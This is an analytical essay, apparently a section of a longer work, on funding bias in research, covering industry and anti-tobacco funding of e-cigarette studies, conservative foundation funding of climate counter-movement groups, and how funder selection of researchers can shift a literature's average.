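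Analysts need to adjust for study quality, because one foundation might fund careful trials and another cheap surveys. But a funder may get the answer it wants by paying for a weak design, and the adjustment would then remove part of the funding effect. Similarly, holding modelling decisions constant could remove the effect that researchers' views on immigration have on their results. Analysts should therefore report the gap both with and without the adjustment. They should also start from lists of grants or registered trials, so that unpublished studies still count.

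The main obstacle is the small number of studies. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 70% against 30%, an analyst would need about 25 studies from each side. A gap of 60% against 40% would require nearly 100 from each side, and 55% against 45% would require about 390. Few narrow questions have attracted that many studies funded by campaigning foundations, even on one side. E-cigarettes are a partial exception, and Hendlin's data on them include funders on both sides. Work on climate change has relied on analysing the texts that funded organisations produce.

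## E-cigarette research, with funders on both sides

E-cigarettes turn a liquid, usually containing nicotine, into a vapour that people inhale. Researchers generally accept that vaping exposes people to fewer toxic substances than smoking, but they disagree about whether to encourage smokers to switch. *Tobacco harm reduction* means replacing cigarettes with products thought to be less dangerous, such as e-cigarettes or snus, a moist tobacco placed under the lip. Its supporters want smokers who can't give up nicotine to have a safer source of it. Its opponents worry about unknown long-term effects, about young people who have never smoked taking up vaping, and about the tobacco companies that sell many of the products.

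Funders with opposite preferences have paid for e-cigarette research, so it is a promising place to look for opposite funding effects. So far, though, researchers have mostly examined funding from companies.

### Who pays, and what they want to find

The four major tobacco companies all make e-cigarettes, as Martínez, Fu and colleagues (2018) noted in *Conflicts of interest in research on electronic cigarettes*. These companies and specialist vaping firms obviously prefer research to conclude that switching to e-cigarettes is safe and effective.

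The Foundation for a Smoke-Free World is harder to classify. It is a nonprofit whose declared aim is to end smoking, but the tobacco company Philip Morris International paid to set it up in 2017. The main review of e-cigarette trials, *Electronic cigarettes for smoking cessation* (Lindson, Livingstone-Banks and colleagues, 2025), describes the foundation as linked to the tobacco industry.

On the other side, Bloomberg Philanthropies, the businessman Michael Bloomberg's charity, supports groups such as the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, which campaigns against flavoured e-cigarettes. Truth Initiative, an American nonprofit, runs campaigns to keep young people from smoking and vaping. US government agencies, including the National Cancer Institute and the FDA, which regulates e-cigarettes as tobacco products, also pay for research.

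A funder that opposes smoking could hope for either favourable or unfavourable findings on e-cigarettes, because they could help end smoking or keep people addicted to nicotine. Cancer Research UK, a charity, funds Lindson and colleagues' review, which is favourable to e-cigarettes as an aid to quitting. Truth Initiative pays the review's senior author, Jamie Hartmann-Boyce, for research consultancy, according to Addiction's *E-cigarettes rated most effective smoking cessation method by new evidence review* (2026). Lega Italiana AntiFumo, an Italian anti-smoking league, paid for six of the studies in the review, and businesses supplied free e-cigarettes for three of them. Lindson and colleagues listed all six as having industry support.

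### Company money and support for harm reduction

*Financial Conflicts of Interest and Stance on Tobacco Harm Reduction* (Hendlin, Vora and colleagues, 2019) is the largest study of funding and opinion in this field. It covers 826 English-language articles published in peer-reviewed journals between January 1992 and July 2016. Two investigators judged each article's stance using a list of 29 arguments for and against harm reduction. A research assistant who had not seen the articles' content used the disclosures to record funding from companies and other ties to them.

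| Company support | In favour | Against | Odds ratio for a favourable stance (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco industry | 91.5% | 1.7% | 59.4 (10.1 to infinity) |
| E-cigarette industry | 93.0% | 3.5% | 20.9 (5.3 to 180.7) |
| Pharmaceutical industry | 71.0% | 22.6% | 2.18 (1.3 to 3.7) |
| None | 41.1% | 48.6% | Comparison group |

The odds ratios exclude the remaining articles, which were neutral or mixed. Only one article with tobacco-industry support opposed harm reduction, so the data can't put an upper limit on that odds ratio. In their text, Hendlin and colleagues give slightly different percentages for the three industries, but the pattern is the same.

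About 60% of the 826 articles were letters, commentaries, editorials or other pieces without new data, so the odds ratios reflect who argues for harm reduction as much as what researchers find. But the association also appears among empirical studies, where the odds ratio for e-cigarette industry support was 16.4. All 32 empirical articles that had tobacco-industry support and took a side favoured harm reduction.

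Hendlin and colleagues acknowledged that the people judging stance might have known about an author's industry ties. The researchers were also connected to one side of the dispute, since all of them worked at the Center for Tobacco Control Research and Education at the University of California, San Francisco, and they thanked Stanton Glantz, a prominent opponent of e-cigarettes, for advice and help with the analysis. The National Cancer Institute funded the study. These facts don't make the odds ratios wrong, and a few doubtful judgements are unlikely to explain a gap as wide as 92% against 41%.

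The result for drug companies is odd, because many of them sell nicotine patches and gum, which compete with e-cigarettes. Reviews of artificial sweeteners funded by competitors tended to reach unfavourable conclusions, but e-cigarette studies funded by drug companies tended to reach favourable ones. Martínez and colleagues found the same pattern in 404 publications on e-cigarettes published by August 2014. Those with company ties, mostly to drug companies, were 2.23 times as likely to reach favourable conclusions as those without.

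A likely explanation is that drug companies support researchers who help people stop smoking. In Martínez and colleagues' sample, 16 of 44 publications about quitting had drug-company ties, compared with 3 of 99 about regulation and marketing. People who treat smokers may welcome any safer source of nicotine, including one their sponsor doesn't sell. If so, an association between funding and conclusions can arise even when the conclusions don't serve the funder's interests.

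Hendlin and colleagues described the articles without company support as "evenly divided". These articles are a mixed group rather than a neutral baseline, like the "nonindustry" group in the meat studies, so the overall figure could hide a strong bias among articles funded by anti-tobacco foundations. Suppose that 100 of roughly 650 such articles had money from foundations opposed to vaping, and only 10 of those 100 favoured harm reduction. About 47% of the other 550 would then have to favour it to produce the overall figure of 41%.

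### Why American and British articles differ

Among articles whose first author worked in the United States, 35% favoured harm reduction and 54% opposed it. In the United Kingdom the figures were 65% and 26.5%.

Company money can't explain all of the difference between countries. If it were the only influence, each country's share of favourable articles would be between 41%, the rate without company support, and 81%, the rate with it. For Britain to reach 65%, about 60% of its articles would have needed company support. The American share is below 41%, so American authors must have been less favourable for some other reason.

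Company money could still explain part of the gap. Martínez and colleagues found ties to e-cigarette companies in 23% of publications with a European first author, compared with 2% of those with a North American first author.

Official advice also differed between Britain and the United States. By 2016, Public Health England and the Royal College of Physicians had both concluded that e-cigarettes were much less harmful than smoking, whereas the US Preventive Services Task Force considered the evidence insufficient to weigh their benefits and harms as an aid to quitting. Researchers may follow their country's official view or help create it. Company money may also have indirectly affected the British advice. Public Health England repeated an estimate that e-cigarettes are 95% safer than cigarettes. According to Hendlin and colleagues, this figure came from a survey of expert opinion that had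 tobacco and e-cigarette funding, and it had no specific empirical evidence behind it.

Researchers in the two countries may also have done different kinds of study. Across Hendlin and colleagues' whole sample, 13 of 18 randomised trials were favourable, compared with 51 of 125 cross-sectional studies, which survey people at a single point in time. A country's research would therefore look less favourable to e-cigarettes if it included more surveys and fewer trials, even if its researchers had no stronger opinions. Hendlin and colleagues did not adjust the national figures for study type or funding.

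American funders are another possible cause. An agency that regulates e-cigarettes might prefer to fund research on their dangers, and researchers who want its grants might propose it. But US agencies have also supported work with results favourable to e-cigarettes. The National Cancer Institute and the FDA's tobacco centre gave some support to the 2026 edition of the Cochrane review of trials, which is summarised in Cochrane's *Can electronic cigarettes help people stop smoking*.

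The national difference seems to have lasted. In March 2026 Peter Shields, an emeritus professor of oncology at Ohio State University, said that the favourable evidence was "not being acknowledged" in the United States. He was speaking to the Science Media Centre, a British organisation that supplies journalists with expert comment.

### Studies of harm

Charlotta Pisinger, Nina Godtfredsen and Anne Mette Bender (2018) compared 94 studies that analysed e-cigarette liquid or vapour, or tested it in the laboratory. Two assessors classified the findings from abstracts that did not identify the authors. Potentially harmful effects or substances appeared in 95.1% of studies without a financial conflict of interest, 39.4% of those with an industry-related conflict, and 7.7% of those with ties to the tobacco industry. Glantz reproduced these results in *E-cig industry-funded research is less likely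 to find harms* (2019).

The funding effect was very large, with an odds ratio for finding no harm of 66.9 (interval 8.1 to 552.9). The percentages alone give an odds ratio of about 30, which is still very large, and the published figure presumably includes some adjustment.

The independent studies are not necessarily more useful to a smoker thinking of switching. A laboratory that looks for any potentially harmful substance in vapour will usually find one, but the smoker needs to know how vapour compares with cigarette smoke. Tests of several brands have found much lower levels of toxic substances in vapour than in smoke. A company can fund a comparison with smoke while an opponent funds one with clean air, and both can report their results accurately. Beef producers likewise choose whether to test beef against chicken or beans.

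Companies have also been accused of selective reporting. *New image, same tactics*, an article on the vaping industry's methods, cites a review of clinical trials sponsored by Juul Labs, an American e-cigarette maker. Only 46% of the outcomes the trials had specified in advance were reported or properly declared.

The strongest complaints about research on the other side concern Glantz's work. In 2024 he and his colleagues published a meta-analysis of 107 studies, mostly population surveys, on e-cigarettes and disease. Selya's *The Updated Meta-Analysis of E-Cigs & Health Outcomes*, a critical blog post, describes the objections. Most people who vape also smoke or used to, and smoking can cause lung and heart disease many years later. Asking only whether someone is a current, former or never smoker doesn't capture how much they smoked or when they stopped.

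Researchers using surveys can also get the order of events wrong. Brad Rodu and Nantaporn Plurphanswat examined a US survey that recorded people's age at diagnosis. Among those who had used e-cigarettes and had one of four conditions, including heart attack and stroke, 93% to 97% had developed the condition before they started vaping. Journals have retracted a 2019 paper on vaping and heart attacks, which Glantz co-wrote, and a paper on vaping and stroke by other researchers.

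Hartmann-Boyce and Jonathan Livingstone-Banks, who co-wrote the Cochrane review, objected that the 2024 meta-analysis had rated all 107 studies at low risk of bias. Their criticism has some credibility because they had no obvious commercial reason to make it.

Glantz and Oliveira da Silva published an update in 2026 that added 18 studies and removed the retracted stroke paper. These changes moved the result for stroke from no difference between vaping and smoking to significantly lower odds among vapers.

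| Condition | Odds ratio, vaping compared with smoking | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease | 0.55 | 0.40 to 0.76 |
| Stroke | 0.62 | 0.47 to 0.82 |
| Cardiovascular disease | 0.76 | 0.58 to 0.99 |
| Asthma | 0.84 | 0.74 to 0.95 |
| Oral disease | 0.89 | 0.78 to 1.02 |
| Metabolic dysfunction | 1.00 | 0.91 to 1.09 |

Glantz and Oliveira da Silva described the disease outcomes of vaping as "indistinguishable from or approaching cigarette use". That is fair for the last two rows, but not for the first two. Selya argues that they treated an apparent benefit as negligible while taking apparent harms of similar size seriously. This looks like spin in the opposite direction from the companies'.

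They did have reason to be concerned about people who both vape and smoke. On most outcomes, these dual users had 22% to 42% higher odds of disease than people who only smoked. If many smokers add vaping to their habit instead of switching, encouraging e-cigarettes could do less good than the table suggests. But heavier smokers and those in poor health may also be more likely to try vaping, which would produce the same figures. The apparent benefits are uncertain too. Selya acknowledges that vapers may be healthier partly because they are younger.

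The retractions and Selya's criticisms show that opponents of vaping can overstate its harms, but neither links these errors to a philanthropic funder. Such overstatement is closer to white hat bias than to a funding effect.

### What happens when reviewers remove company-funded trials

Randomised trials of quitting avoid many of the problems with surveys. Researchers assign smokers at random to e-cigarettes or something else, then check months later who has stopped smoking, often with a breath or saliva test. The August 2026 edition of the Cochrane review covers 80 studies and 29,861 adults. For every 100 people who try to quit, 8 to 10 might succeed with nicotine e-cigarettes, compared with 6 with nicotine replacement such as patches or gum, according to Cochrane. The new edition adds nine trials, but Hartmann-Boyce told The Pharmaceutical Journal (*Vapes more effective than other smoking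 cessation methods, Cochrane review finds*) that the main conclusions had not changed.

In the November 2025 edition, Lindson and colleagues recalculated each result without the trials that had tobacco or vaping industry support. Each of the three main comparisons included one such trial. The figures below are risk ratios for quitting smoking for at least six months, so a value above 1 favours nicotine e-cigarettes.

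| Compared with | All trials | Without the industry-supported trial | Source of the removed trial's support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nicotine replacement | 1.55 (1.28 to 1.88) | 1.66 (1.33 to 2.07) | E-cigarette industry |
| E-cigarettes without nicotine | 1.34 (1.06 to 1.70) | 1.29 (1.01 to 1.65) | Lega Italiana AntiFumo |
| Counselling alone or no support | 1.78 (1.42 to 2.25) | 1.54 (1.31 to 1.82) | Juul Labs |

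E-cigarettes still helped more people quit in every comparison. Against nicotine replacement, the estimate rose because the company-funded trial had been less favourable than the others. (Lindson and colleagues' text gives the new figure as 1.60, not 1.66.) Against counselling or no support, the apparent benefit fell from 78% more quitters to 54% more. The Juul trial may have exaggerated the benefit, but it may also have tested a better product, since it used a newer pod device that can deliver nicotine more efficiently than many early e-cigarettes.

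These changes are small compared with Hendlin and colleagues' odds ratios of 21 and 59. A company can influence the argument of a commentary more easily than the number of people who pass a test for smoking. But one trial per comparison is too few to measure a funding effect, and none of the 11 studies that Lindson and colleagues rated at low risk of bias had industry support.

The trials also make it harder to judge the earlier articles by whether they turned out to be right. The best later trials on sugary drinks went against the drink companies, but later trials on e-cigarettes supported the manufacturers' claim that their products help people quit smoking. Company-funded authors were right about that, although their funding gave them a reason to say it whatever the evidence. The trials don't settle other disputed questions, such as the effects of decades of vaping or how many young people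 take it up.

### Reviews that stop short of their results

Supporters of e-cigarettes have tried to show that researchers resist this evidence. In *Reverse spin bias* (2026), Renée O'Leary, Giusy Rita Maria La Rosa and Riccardo Polosa coined the title term for reviews that find a significant benefit and then dismiss it. They noticed the pattern while preparing an overview of reviews on e-cigarettes and quitting smoking.

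Tobacco Reporter's *'Reverse Spin Bias' Impacting Vape Studies* reports that 13 of 16 systematic reviews published between 2021 and 2025 found e-cigarettes significantly more effective than the alternatives, but only three of those 13 recommended them. Barnett's *When Researchers Undermine Their Own Evidence*, a summary of the paper, reports that five of the other ten advised against e-cigarettes and five made no recommendation.

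O'Leary and her colleagues identified five ways in which reviewers dismissed their own findings:

- calling the evidence as a whole inconsistent or insufficient
- dismissing individual studies as small or poor without a standard assessment of their quality
- appealing to unclear or hypothetical future risks
- rejecting the treatment for reasons unrelated to its measured effects
- leaving favourable results out of the discussion

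The last of these is a clear fault in a review. Whether the others are faults depends on the case, because a treatment can work and still be unwise to recommend. A reviewer might reasonably worry about long-term safety, and Lindson and colleagues themselves call for longer and larger trials to evaluate it. A review can also reasonably make no recommendation. Lindson and colleagues, for example, conclude by stating how strong the evidence is and leave the decision to others. Counting the five reviews that made no recommendation together with the five that advised against e-cigarettes may therefore make the bias look more common than it is.

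Different reviews agree closely on the basic result. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) examined 14 reviews in an overview also called *Electronic cigarettes for smoking cessation*, and all 21 pooled comparisons they found favoured nicotine e-cigarettes for quitting. It is less clear why so few reviewers recommend them. O'Leary and her colleagues suggest some may want to improve their chances of publication or to defend a position they already hold, but they call this speculation. They found similar cases in reviews of medical cannabis for pain, which suggests that general wariness of controversial drugs may be part of the explanation.

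The critics have funders too. O'Leary declared in a 2023 *Correction* to an earlier paper on spin (O'Leary, La Rosa and colleagues) that within the previous five years she had worked under contract for ECLAT, a company that had received money from the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World. Polosa led three of the trials that Lindson and colleagues marked as having industry support. On the other side, the Tobacco Control Research Group at the University of Bath, which has investigated the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World, receives money from Bloomberg Philanthropies. Each group has looked for bias among people whose conclusions its own funders would dislike. Either group may be right, and readers can check the 16 reviews or the foundation's records themselves, but neither is likely to examine its own side as closely.

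### The missing measurement of anti-tobacco money

Hendlin, Pisinger, Martínez and their respective colleagues all sorted studies by whether the studies had ties to companies. None measured whether money from anti-tobacco philanthropies goes with unfavourable findings about e-cigarettes. O'Leary and her colleagues compared reviewers' results with their recommendations, but did not compare reviewers who had different funders. These researchers have therefore measured the companies' effect several times and found it large, but they have not tested the allegation that anti-tobacco philanthropy has an opposite funding effect.

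Researchers could start with Hendlin and colleagues' collection, rechecking the articles without company support and marking those with money from anti-tobacco groups. But the collection ends in July 2016, before the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World existed. A fair test of the present dispute would need newer articles, sorted by each funder's prior position on vaping rather than on smoking, which Cancer Research UK and the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids both oppose.

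## Conservative foundations and the texts of the climate counter-movement

Some American foundations support think tanks and advocacy groups that dispute climate science or oppose laws to cut emissions. Sociologists call these groups the *climate counter-movement*. Researchers have traced the groups' funding sources and compared them with what the groups wrote. No one has yet made that comparison for anti-tobacco philanthropy.

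### How much of the money went to climate work

In *Institutionalizing delay* (2014), an early estimate of the movement's funding, the sociologist Robert Brulle found 91 organisations with a combined income of about $900 million a year, including $64 million in foundation grants that he could trace. That income paid for everything the groups did, not just their work against climate policy. The biggest recipients of grants included the American Enterprise Institute and the Heritage Foundation, which also publish on subjects such as taxes and defence.

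Brulle, Hall and colleagues (2021), in *Obstructing action*, estimated how much of their spending 128 groups devoted to climate and energy between 2003 and 2018. They collected more than 615,000 documents from the groups' websites and used a computer model to find those mainly about climate or energy. They then multiplied each group's yearly spending by the share of its documents on those subjects. For example, a group that spent $50 million and devoted 6% of its documents to climate and energy would be counted as spending $3 million on them.

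| Yearly average | What it measures | Groups | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| $900 million | All income | 91 | 2003–2010 |
| $64 million | Traceable foundation grants for any purpose | 91 | 2003–2010 |
| $616 million | All contributions for any purpose | 128 | 2003–2018 |
| $166 million | Traceable foundation grants for any purpose | 128 | 2003–2018 |
| $36 million | Estimated spending on climate and energy | 128 | 2003–2018 |

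The $64 million and $36 million figures measure different things. The first is what foundations gave the groups for any purpose, while the second is what the groups spent on climate and energy from all funding sources. The update also traced far more foundation money than the original study, probably because it covered more groups, later years and more sources of grant records.

The two studies are compatible. The $36 million is about 6% of the $616 million in contributions, and 6% of the original $900 million would be a little over $50 million.

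The $36 million is still a rough figure. Brulle and colleagues describe the climate share as about 8%, which doesn't match their own totals. Their method gives a short blog post the same weight as a long report. It also identifies a document's subject but not its position, so a paper supporting a gas pipeline and one denying that the planet is warming would both count as climate obstruction.

### Hidden donors

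Thirty-seven funders supplied about two-thirds of the traceable grants, according to *Who's Funding the Climate Counter-Movement?*, an article on the 2021 study. Most were conservative family foundations. The ExxonMobil Foundation supplied about 1% and the John Templeton Foundation, which paid for the prayer trial, about 2%. Grant records seldom give a meaningful purpose, so these figures don't show that either foundation was paying for work on climate.

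DonorsTrust and Donors Capital Fund, two linked organisations, were the largest source, with 13.7% of the traceable grants. They run *donor-advised funds*, which pass donors' money on to charities the donors recommend. Tax records list the fund as the giver, so outsiders can't identify the original donor. CMD, a watchdog group, looked at a narrower set of leading climate-denial organisations and found that half of their traceable funding in the tax years 2014 to 2020 came through these two funds.

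Most of the money doesn't appear in grant records. Brulle and colleagues could not identify the source of 74% of contributions. Adding grants from DonorsTrust and its partner, whose original donors are also unknown, raises the figure to about 78%. Some of this money could be small gifts from the public. Brulle suspected that it came in large cheques from rich individuals, but acknowledged that "there's no way to prove it".

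This secrecy weakens any comparison between groups with and without a particular donor's money. A group that seems to have received no money from an oil company may have received some through a donor-advised fund. Misclassifying such groups would usually make the two sets look more alike than they are.

### How a topic model works

The sociologist Justin Farrell examined whether groups with corporate funding wrote about different subjects from groups without it. He had 40,785 texts, too many to read closely, so he used a *topic model*, a statistical method for finding words that tend to occur in the same documents.

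The program counts how often each word appears in each document, regardless of word order. The researcher usually chooses the number of topics. In the model, a topic is a list of words with a probability for each, and a document is a mixture of topics.

Suppose a press release is 70% about the benefits of carbon dioxide and 30% about energy production. The word "plants" makes up 4% of the words in the carbon dioxide topic, because the gas helps plants grow. It makes up 1% of the words in the energy topic, because of power plants. The model then expects "plants" to make up 3.1% of the press release:

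0.7 × 4% + 0.3 × 1% = 2.8% + 0.3% = 3.1%

Each use of "plants" in this press release has a 90% chance (2.8 / 3.1) of belonging to the carbon dioxide topic. In a document that was 10% about carbon dioxide and 90% about energy, the chance would be 31%.

The program starts with a rough guess at the topics and percentages, works out which topic each word probably belongs to, and uses the result to improve the guess. It repeats these steps until the numbers barely change. The researcher then looks at the most typical words in each topic and gives it a name.

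Farrell's version of the model also used the year of each text and whether its publisher had corporate funding, so he could estimate how much attention funded and unfunded groups gave to a topic each year.

Like the model that Brulle and colleagues later used, this one identifies the subjects of texts but not the opinions they express. It could assign an article claiming that warming had stopped and an article rebutting that claim to the same topic.

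### What the funded groups wrote

In *Corporate funding and ideological polarization about climate change*, Farrell (2015) studied texts that 164 organisations sceptical of climate change produced between 1993 and 2013. He counted a group as funded if it had received money from ExxonMobil or from the foundations of the Koch family, who own the oil and chemicals company Koch Industries. DeSmog, a website that campaigns against climate denial, reports that 84 of the 164 groups had received such money.

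The model produced 26 topics, which Farrell listed in a presentation, *Climate Change Politics and Machine Learning*. He charted four of them by funding:

- recent temperature trends
- energy production
- the benefits of carbon dioxide
- climate change as part of a long-term natural cycle

All four charted topics became more common among the funded groups. Mother Jones' *Here’s a Look at the Memes That Climate Denialists Are Funding* points out that they took off at about the same time, between 2007 and 2009. The unfunded groups never adopted the argument that carbon dioxide is good. The four charts don't show whether the two sets of groups also differed on the other 22 topics.

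Farrell attributed the pattern to the money. In Shelton (2015), *Study looks at the role of corporate funding in climate change discussion*, a Yale news release, he said that over time the funding had "aligned their messages". But Al Gore's film *An Inconvenient Truth* came out in 2006, and voters elected a Democratic president in 2008. Mother Jones noted that either event could have set off the surge. Funded groups may have responded more strongly to these events because they were larger or more interested in national politics.

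In a companion paper, Farrell (2016) compared the groups' texts with news coverage and the words of presidents and members of Congress. He used *cosine similarity*, which represents each text as a list of numbers and measures how closely the proportions in two lists match. In a simple version with two words, a text that uses them 3 and 4 times and one that uses them 6 and 8 times would score 1. Texts with no words in common would score 0.

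The funded groups' texts were more similar to news coverage, and Farrell's presentation describes these groups as more "semantically influential in media". But cosine similarity doesn't show who influenced whom. Journalists may have picked up the groups' language, or groups with large press offices may have been quicker to comment on stories already in the news.

### Ties to organised philanthropy

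Farrell (2019), in *The growth of climate change misinformation in US philanthropy*, looked for contrarian groups in the records of the Philanthropy Roundtable, a moderately right-leaning association of donors that gave rise to DonorsTrust. He gathered the names of people and organisations from the Roundtable's events, publications and board between 1997 and 2017, then searched them for 116 contrarian organisations and 3,532 people connected to them. Each appearance counted as a match, so someone who spoke at a conference in 2001 and featured in the Roundtable's magazine in 2008 would produce two matches.

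Matches for people rose from 30 in 1997 to more than 150 within ten years. About 63 of the 116 organisations had received money from ExxonMobil or Koch. Of these, 42 appeared in the records at least once, compared with 4 of the other 53 or so.

Five organisations produced 70% of the appearances, which makes the size of the difference hard to estimate. Farrell adjusted for an organisation's assets, its age, the year and whether it had published its own contrarian texts. His coefficient implies that funded organisations had about 13 times as many matches as unfunded ones, but the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 1.1 to about 160.

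A match is also a much weaker link than a grant. An economist from a contrarian think tank who spoke about taxes, or whom the magazine mentioned in passing, would count. Farrell deliberately excluded left-leaning philanthropy, on the grounds that earlier research had not linked it to doubt about climate change. His results therefore describe one conservative network, although the title refers to "US philanthropy". He also left open whether donors had sought out the contrarian groups or the reverse.

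### Donors and attacks on climate scientists

Coan, Boussalis and colleagues (2021), in *Computer-assisted classification of contrarian claims about climate change*, identified particular claims, which a topic model can't do. They collected 255,449 documents from 20 conservative think tanks and 33 blogs. Volunteers sorted sample paragraphs into those with no contrarian claim and those with one of five kinds:

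- warming isn't happening
- humans aren't causing it
- its effects won't be bad
- the proposed solutions won't work
- climate science or the climate movement is unreliable

A language model learned from these examples and classified the remaining paragraphs.

Coan and colleagues then matched the claims with Brulle's original funding data, which was possible for only 14 think tanks. They calculated how much of each think tank's funding came from ten "key" donors, including DonorsTrust, the Koch foundations and the ExxonMobil Foundation.

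When the key donors' share was 10 percentage points higher, attacks on climate science or the movement took up about 4 points more of a think tank's claims. Claims that warming was unreal, natural or harmless took up 2 points more, and claims that solutions wouldn't work took up 6 points less. Because the shares have to add up to 100%, the 6-point fall is not independent of the two rises.

With 14 think tanks, one or two unusual ones can produce much of a trend. The Heartland Institute, for example, is a prominent contrarian group that relies heavily on the key donors. The category of attacks is also broad, covering criticism of climate models and accusations of alarmism or hypocrisy against politicians and journalists as well as scientists. The result is therefore weak evidence that these donors paid for attacks on scientists in particular.

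### Whether money changed the message

The funding could have changed what groups wrote, or donors could have picked groups whose existing writing they liked. Coan and colleagues write that money "tends to flow" to organisations that attack climate science and scientists, wording that fits the second explanation. Neither their analysis nor Farrell's can show which explanation is correct, and the same problem arises with research grants.

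Comparing groups before and after their first grant would help. Suppose a think tank devoted 5% of its texts to the benefits of carbon dioxide before it received Koch money and 15% afterwards. If similar groups without the money went from 5% to 12% over the same years, the grant could explain at most 3 of the 10 points. Farrell's 2019 analysis can't be used this way because it recorded whether, but not when, a group had received ExxonMobil or Koch money.

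Political events affected the texts. Coan and colleagues found that think tanks wrote more about the harm from climate policies when Congress was considering a climate bill. In the second quarter of 2009, as the House of Representatives narrowly passed one, this argument made up more than 40% of their claims. Donors may have given more for the same reason, in which case donations and these claims would have risen together even if neither caused the other.

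Donors can also change what the public reads without changing the views of the groups they fund. For example, a think tank that already opposed climate laws could use a grant to hire more writers, and its arguments would become more common.

### Profit and cause together

Farrell defined "corporate funding" as money from ExxonMobil and the Koch foundations. ExxonMobil is clearly a commercial sponsor. The Koch foundations are nonprofits that promote free markets, but the family behind them owns a business that climate laws could hurt. Opposing regulation would serve both the family's beliefs and its wealth, so Farrell's results can't show which of the two mattered.

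A better test would compare ExxonMobil's grantees with those of conservative foundations that have no ties to the energy business. If both groups produced the same messages, a financial stake in oil would look less important. The test would have to exclude donor-advised funds, because their money could have come from either kind of donor.

Conservative funding doesn't always lead to climate contrarianism. Brulle and colleagues began with 508 candidate organisations, many of them from two networks of free-market groups, and found that 380 showed no engagement with climate change. They concluded that the counter-movement is a subset of a larger conservative movement. Many donors were probably funding that larger movement, with climate arguments a small part of what their money supported.

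Most of the texts are also advocacy rather than research. Farrell's collection included some published papers, but also press releases, policy statements and blog posts. Think tanks issue press releases to argue for a position, so agreement between a press release and a donor's views is less surprising than agreement between a clinical trial and its sponsor's. The odds ratios for e-cigarettes had a milder form of this problem, because many of the articles behind them were letters or commentaries.

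The *Fossil Fuel Front Group Field Guide* (2026), by the campaign group Consumer Watchdog, reports that 25 of 38 organisations (66%) that filed briefs supporting the oil companies Suncor and Exxon had financial ties to the defendants, the wider industry or foundations that had funded climate denial. Judges would want to know about these ties, but the guide doesn't report how common they are among similar organisations that stayed out of the case, so the figure doesn't show that the money prompted the briefs.

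There is less evidence about research itself. Inside Climate News' *Fossil Fuel Funding Is ‘Embedded’ Across Academia* reports that oil and gas companies have paid for university work for decades, but that much of the data is not public. A Koch foundation also helped pay for Berkeley Earth, a project that rechecked the temperature record. That project is a more direct test of whether a donor's views affect findings than press releases are.

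### Foundations that favour climate action

Foundations also fund the other side of the climate debate. Matthew Nisbet, a communication researcher, has studied the grants of foundations that favour climate action, much as Brulle studied conservative grants. The next step would be to compare what these foundations' grantees wrote with what similar groups wrote without such grants. Brulle, Farrell and Coan and their colleagues collected texts only from groups they had classed as contrarian.

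According to Brulle and colleagues, conservative foundations tend to support institutions for many years, while progressive ones tend to fund individual research projects and short-term efforts. Long-term support lets a donor choose a like-minded group and leave it alone. A project grant gives the donor more say over the research question, and the grantee soon has to apply for another grant. Progressive foundations may therefore have more chance to influence individual studies, even though conservative ones have built a more unified movement.

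Data on funding bias in research are scarce, even in the best available test. Weinkle, Glover and colleagues (2026), in *Conflicts of Interest, Funding Support, and Author Affiliation in Peer-Reviewed Research*, examined 82 papers on climate change and hurricanes. None of the 331 authors had disclosed a conflict of interest, so there were no disclosed conflicts to compare with the papers' findings.

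A draft of the study included a result about authors funded by non-governmental organisations. Jessica Weinkle explained in a blog post, *Let's talk about conflicts of interest in climate change research*, that only nine papers had such funding and seven of them shared an author. A reviewer objected that nobody could separate the effect of the funding from that of the author, and the team dropped the result.

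Papers from 2016 or later had 17 times the odds of linking climate change to hurricanes. This could reflect better evidence, a change in scientific fashion or both. Journals with a higher *impact factor*, a measure of how often other papers cite their articles, were also more likely to publish papers that found a link. This could happen if prominent journals prefer striking results, regardless of who funded the research.

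Commercial and mission-driven interests overlap on this side too. Weinkle argues that insurers and firms that sell risk models have shaped research on extreme weather because they can make money from estimates of climate risk. In testimony to the US Senate, she described conflicts of interest among climate researchers, advocacy organisations and the financial industry, and said these had encouraged the use of implausibly high emissions scenarios. Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist who supported her testimony in *When scientific integrity is undermined in pursuit of financial and political gain*, argues that conflicts of interest matter wherever the money comes from. Their examples show that such conflicts exist, but her hurricane study could not measure whether they change results.

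### Who studies the counter-movement

The scholars who study contrarian groups also have funders and views. An environmental institute at Brown University partly funded the 2021 study by Brulle and colleagues, who declared no competing interests. Brulle is research director of the Climate Social Science Network, which presented the results in *Obstructing action* (2021) as evidence about "climate change obstruction activities".

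Coan and colleagues recruited their 30 volunteers from Skeptical Science, a website that rebuts contrarian arguments. They had first tried 60 students, who agreed with one another only slightly more than chance would predict. The volunteers knew the subject better, but they had also taken a side in the dispute. Coan and colleagues reduced the risk of bias by hiding who had written each paragraph and having at least three people code it.

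Choosing which groups to study leaves more room for opinion. *Globalizing opposition to pro-environmental institutions*, a study of such groups around the world, says that "a committed group of scholars and activists" built the lists this research relies on. Brulle and colleagues drew on DeSmog's list and an earlier one by Farrell, so errors in one study could carry over to another.

Tax returns show how much money the Heritage Foundation received, but not whether it belongs to a climate counter-movement. Researchers with different politics could recode the 508 candidate organizations without seeing their donors, then recalculate the $36 million estimate. Because the groups with the largest budgets account for about 60% of that estimate, classifying a few large think tanks differently could change it considerably.

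## Whether funders choose agreeable researchers or press them

A funder can get the findings it prefers through *selection* or *pressure*. Selection means choosing whom and what to fund, without any researcher changing their view. Pressure means that the funder, or the hope of another grant from it, changes what a researcher does or writes. Because selection requires no dishonesty, researchers who deny that a funder influenced them may be telling the truth even when funding has slanted their field.

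### How choosing researchers shifts the average

Suppose 100 teams have independently estimated how many deaths a chemical causes per million people. Their estimates follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, so about two-thirds lie between 40 and 60. A donor who campaigns against the chemical funds the 20 teams with the highest estimates. Those teams' estimates average 64, 1.4 standard deviations above the average for all 100 teams.

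The 1.4 is the average of the highest fifth of a normal distribution, measured in standard deviations above the overall average. That fifth starts at 0.84 standard deviations, where the height of the curve is 0.28. Dividing 0.28 by the share of teams beyond that point (0.2) gives 1.4.

The other 80 teams average 46.5. If the grants let each funded team publish three papers for every one an unfunded team publishes, the average estimate of deaths across the papers will be 54. A reader who averages the literature will therefore get a higher figure than someone who polls the teams, even though every team has reported exactly what it believes.

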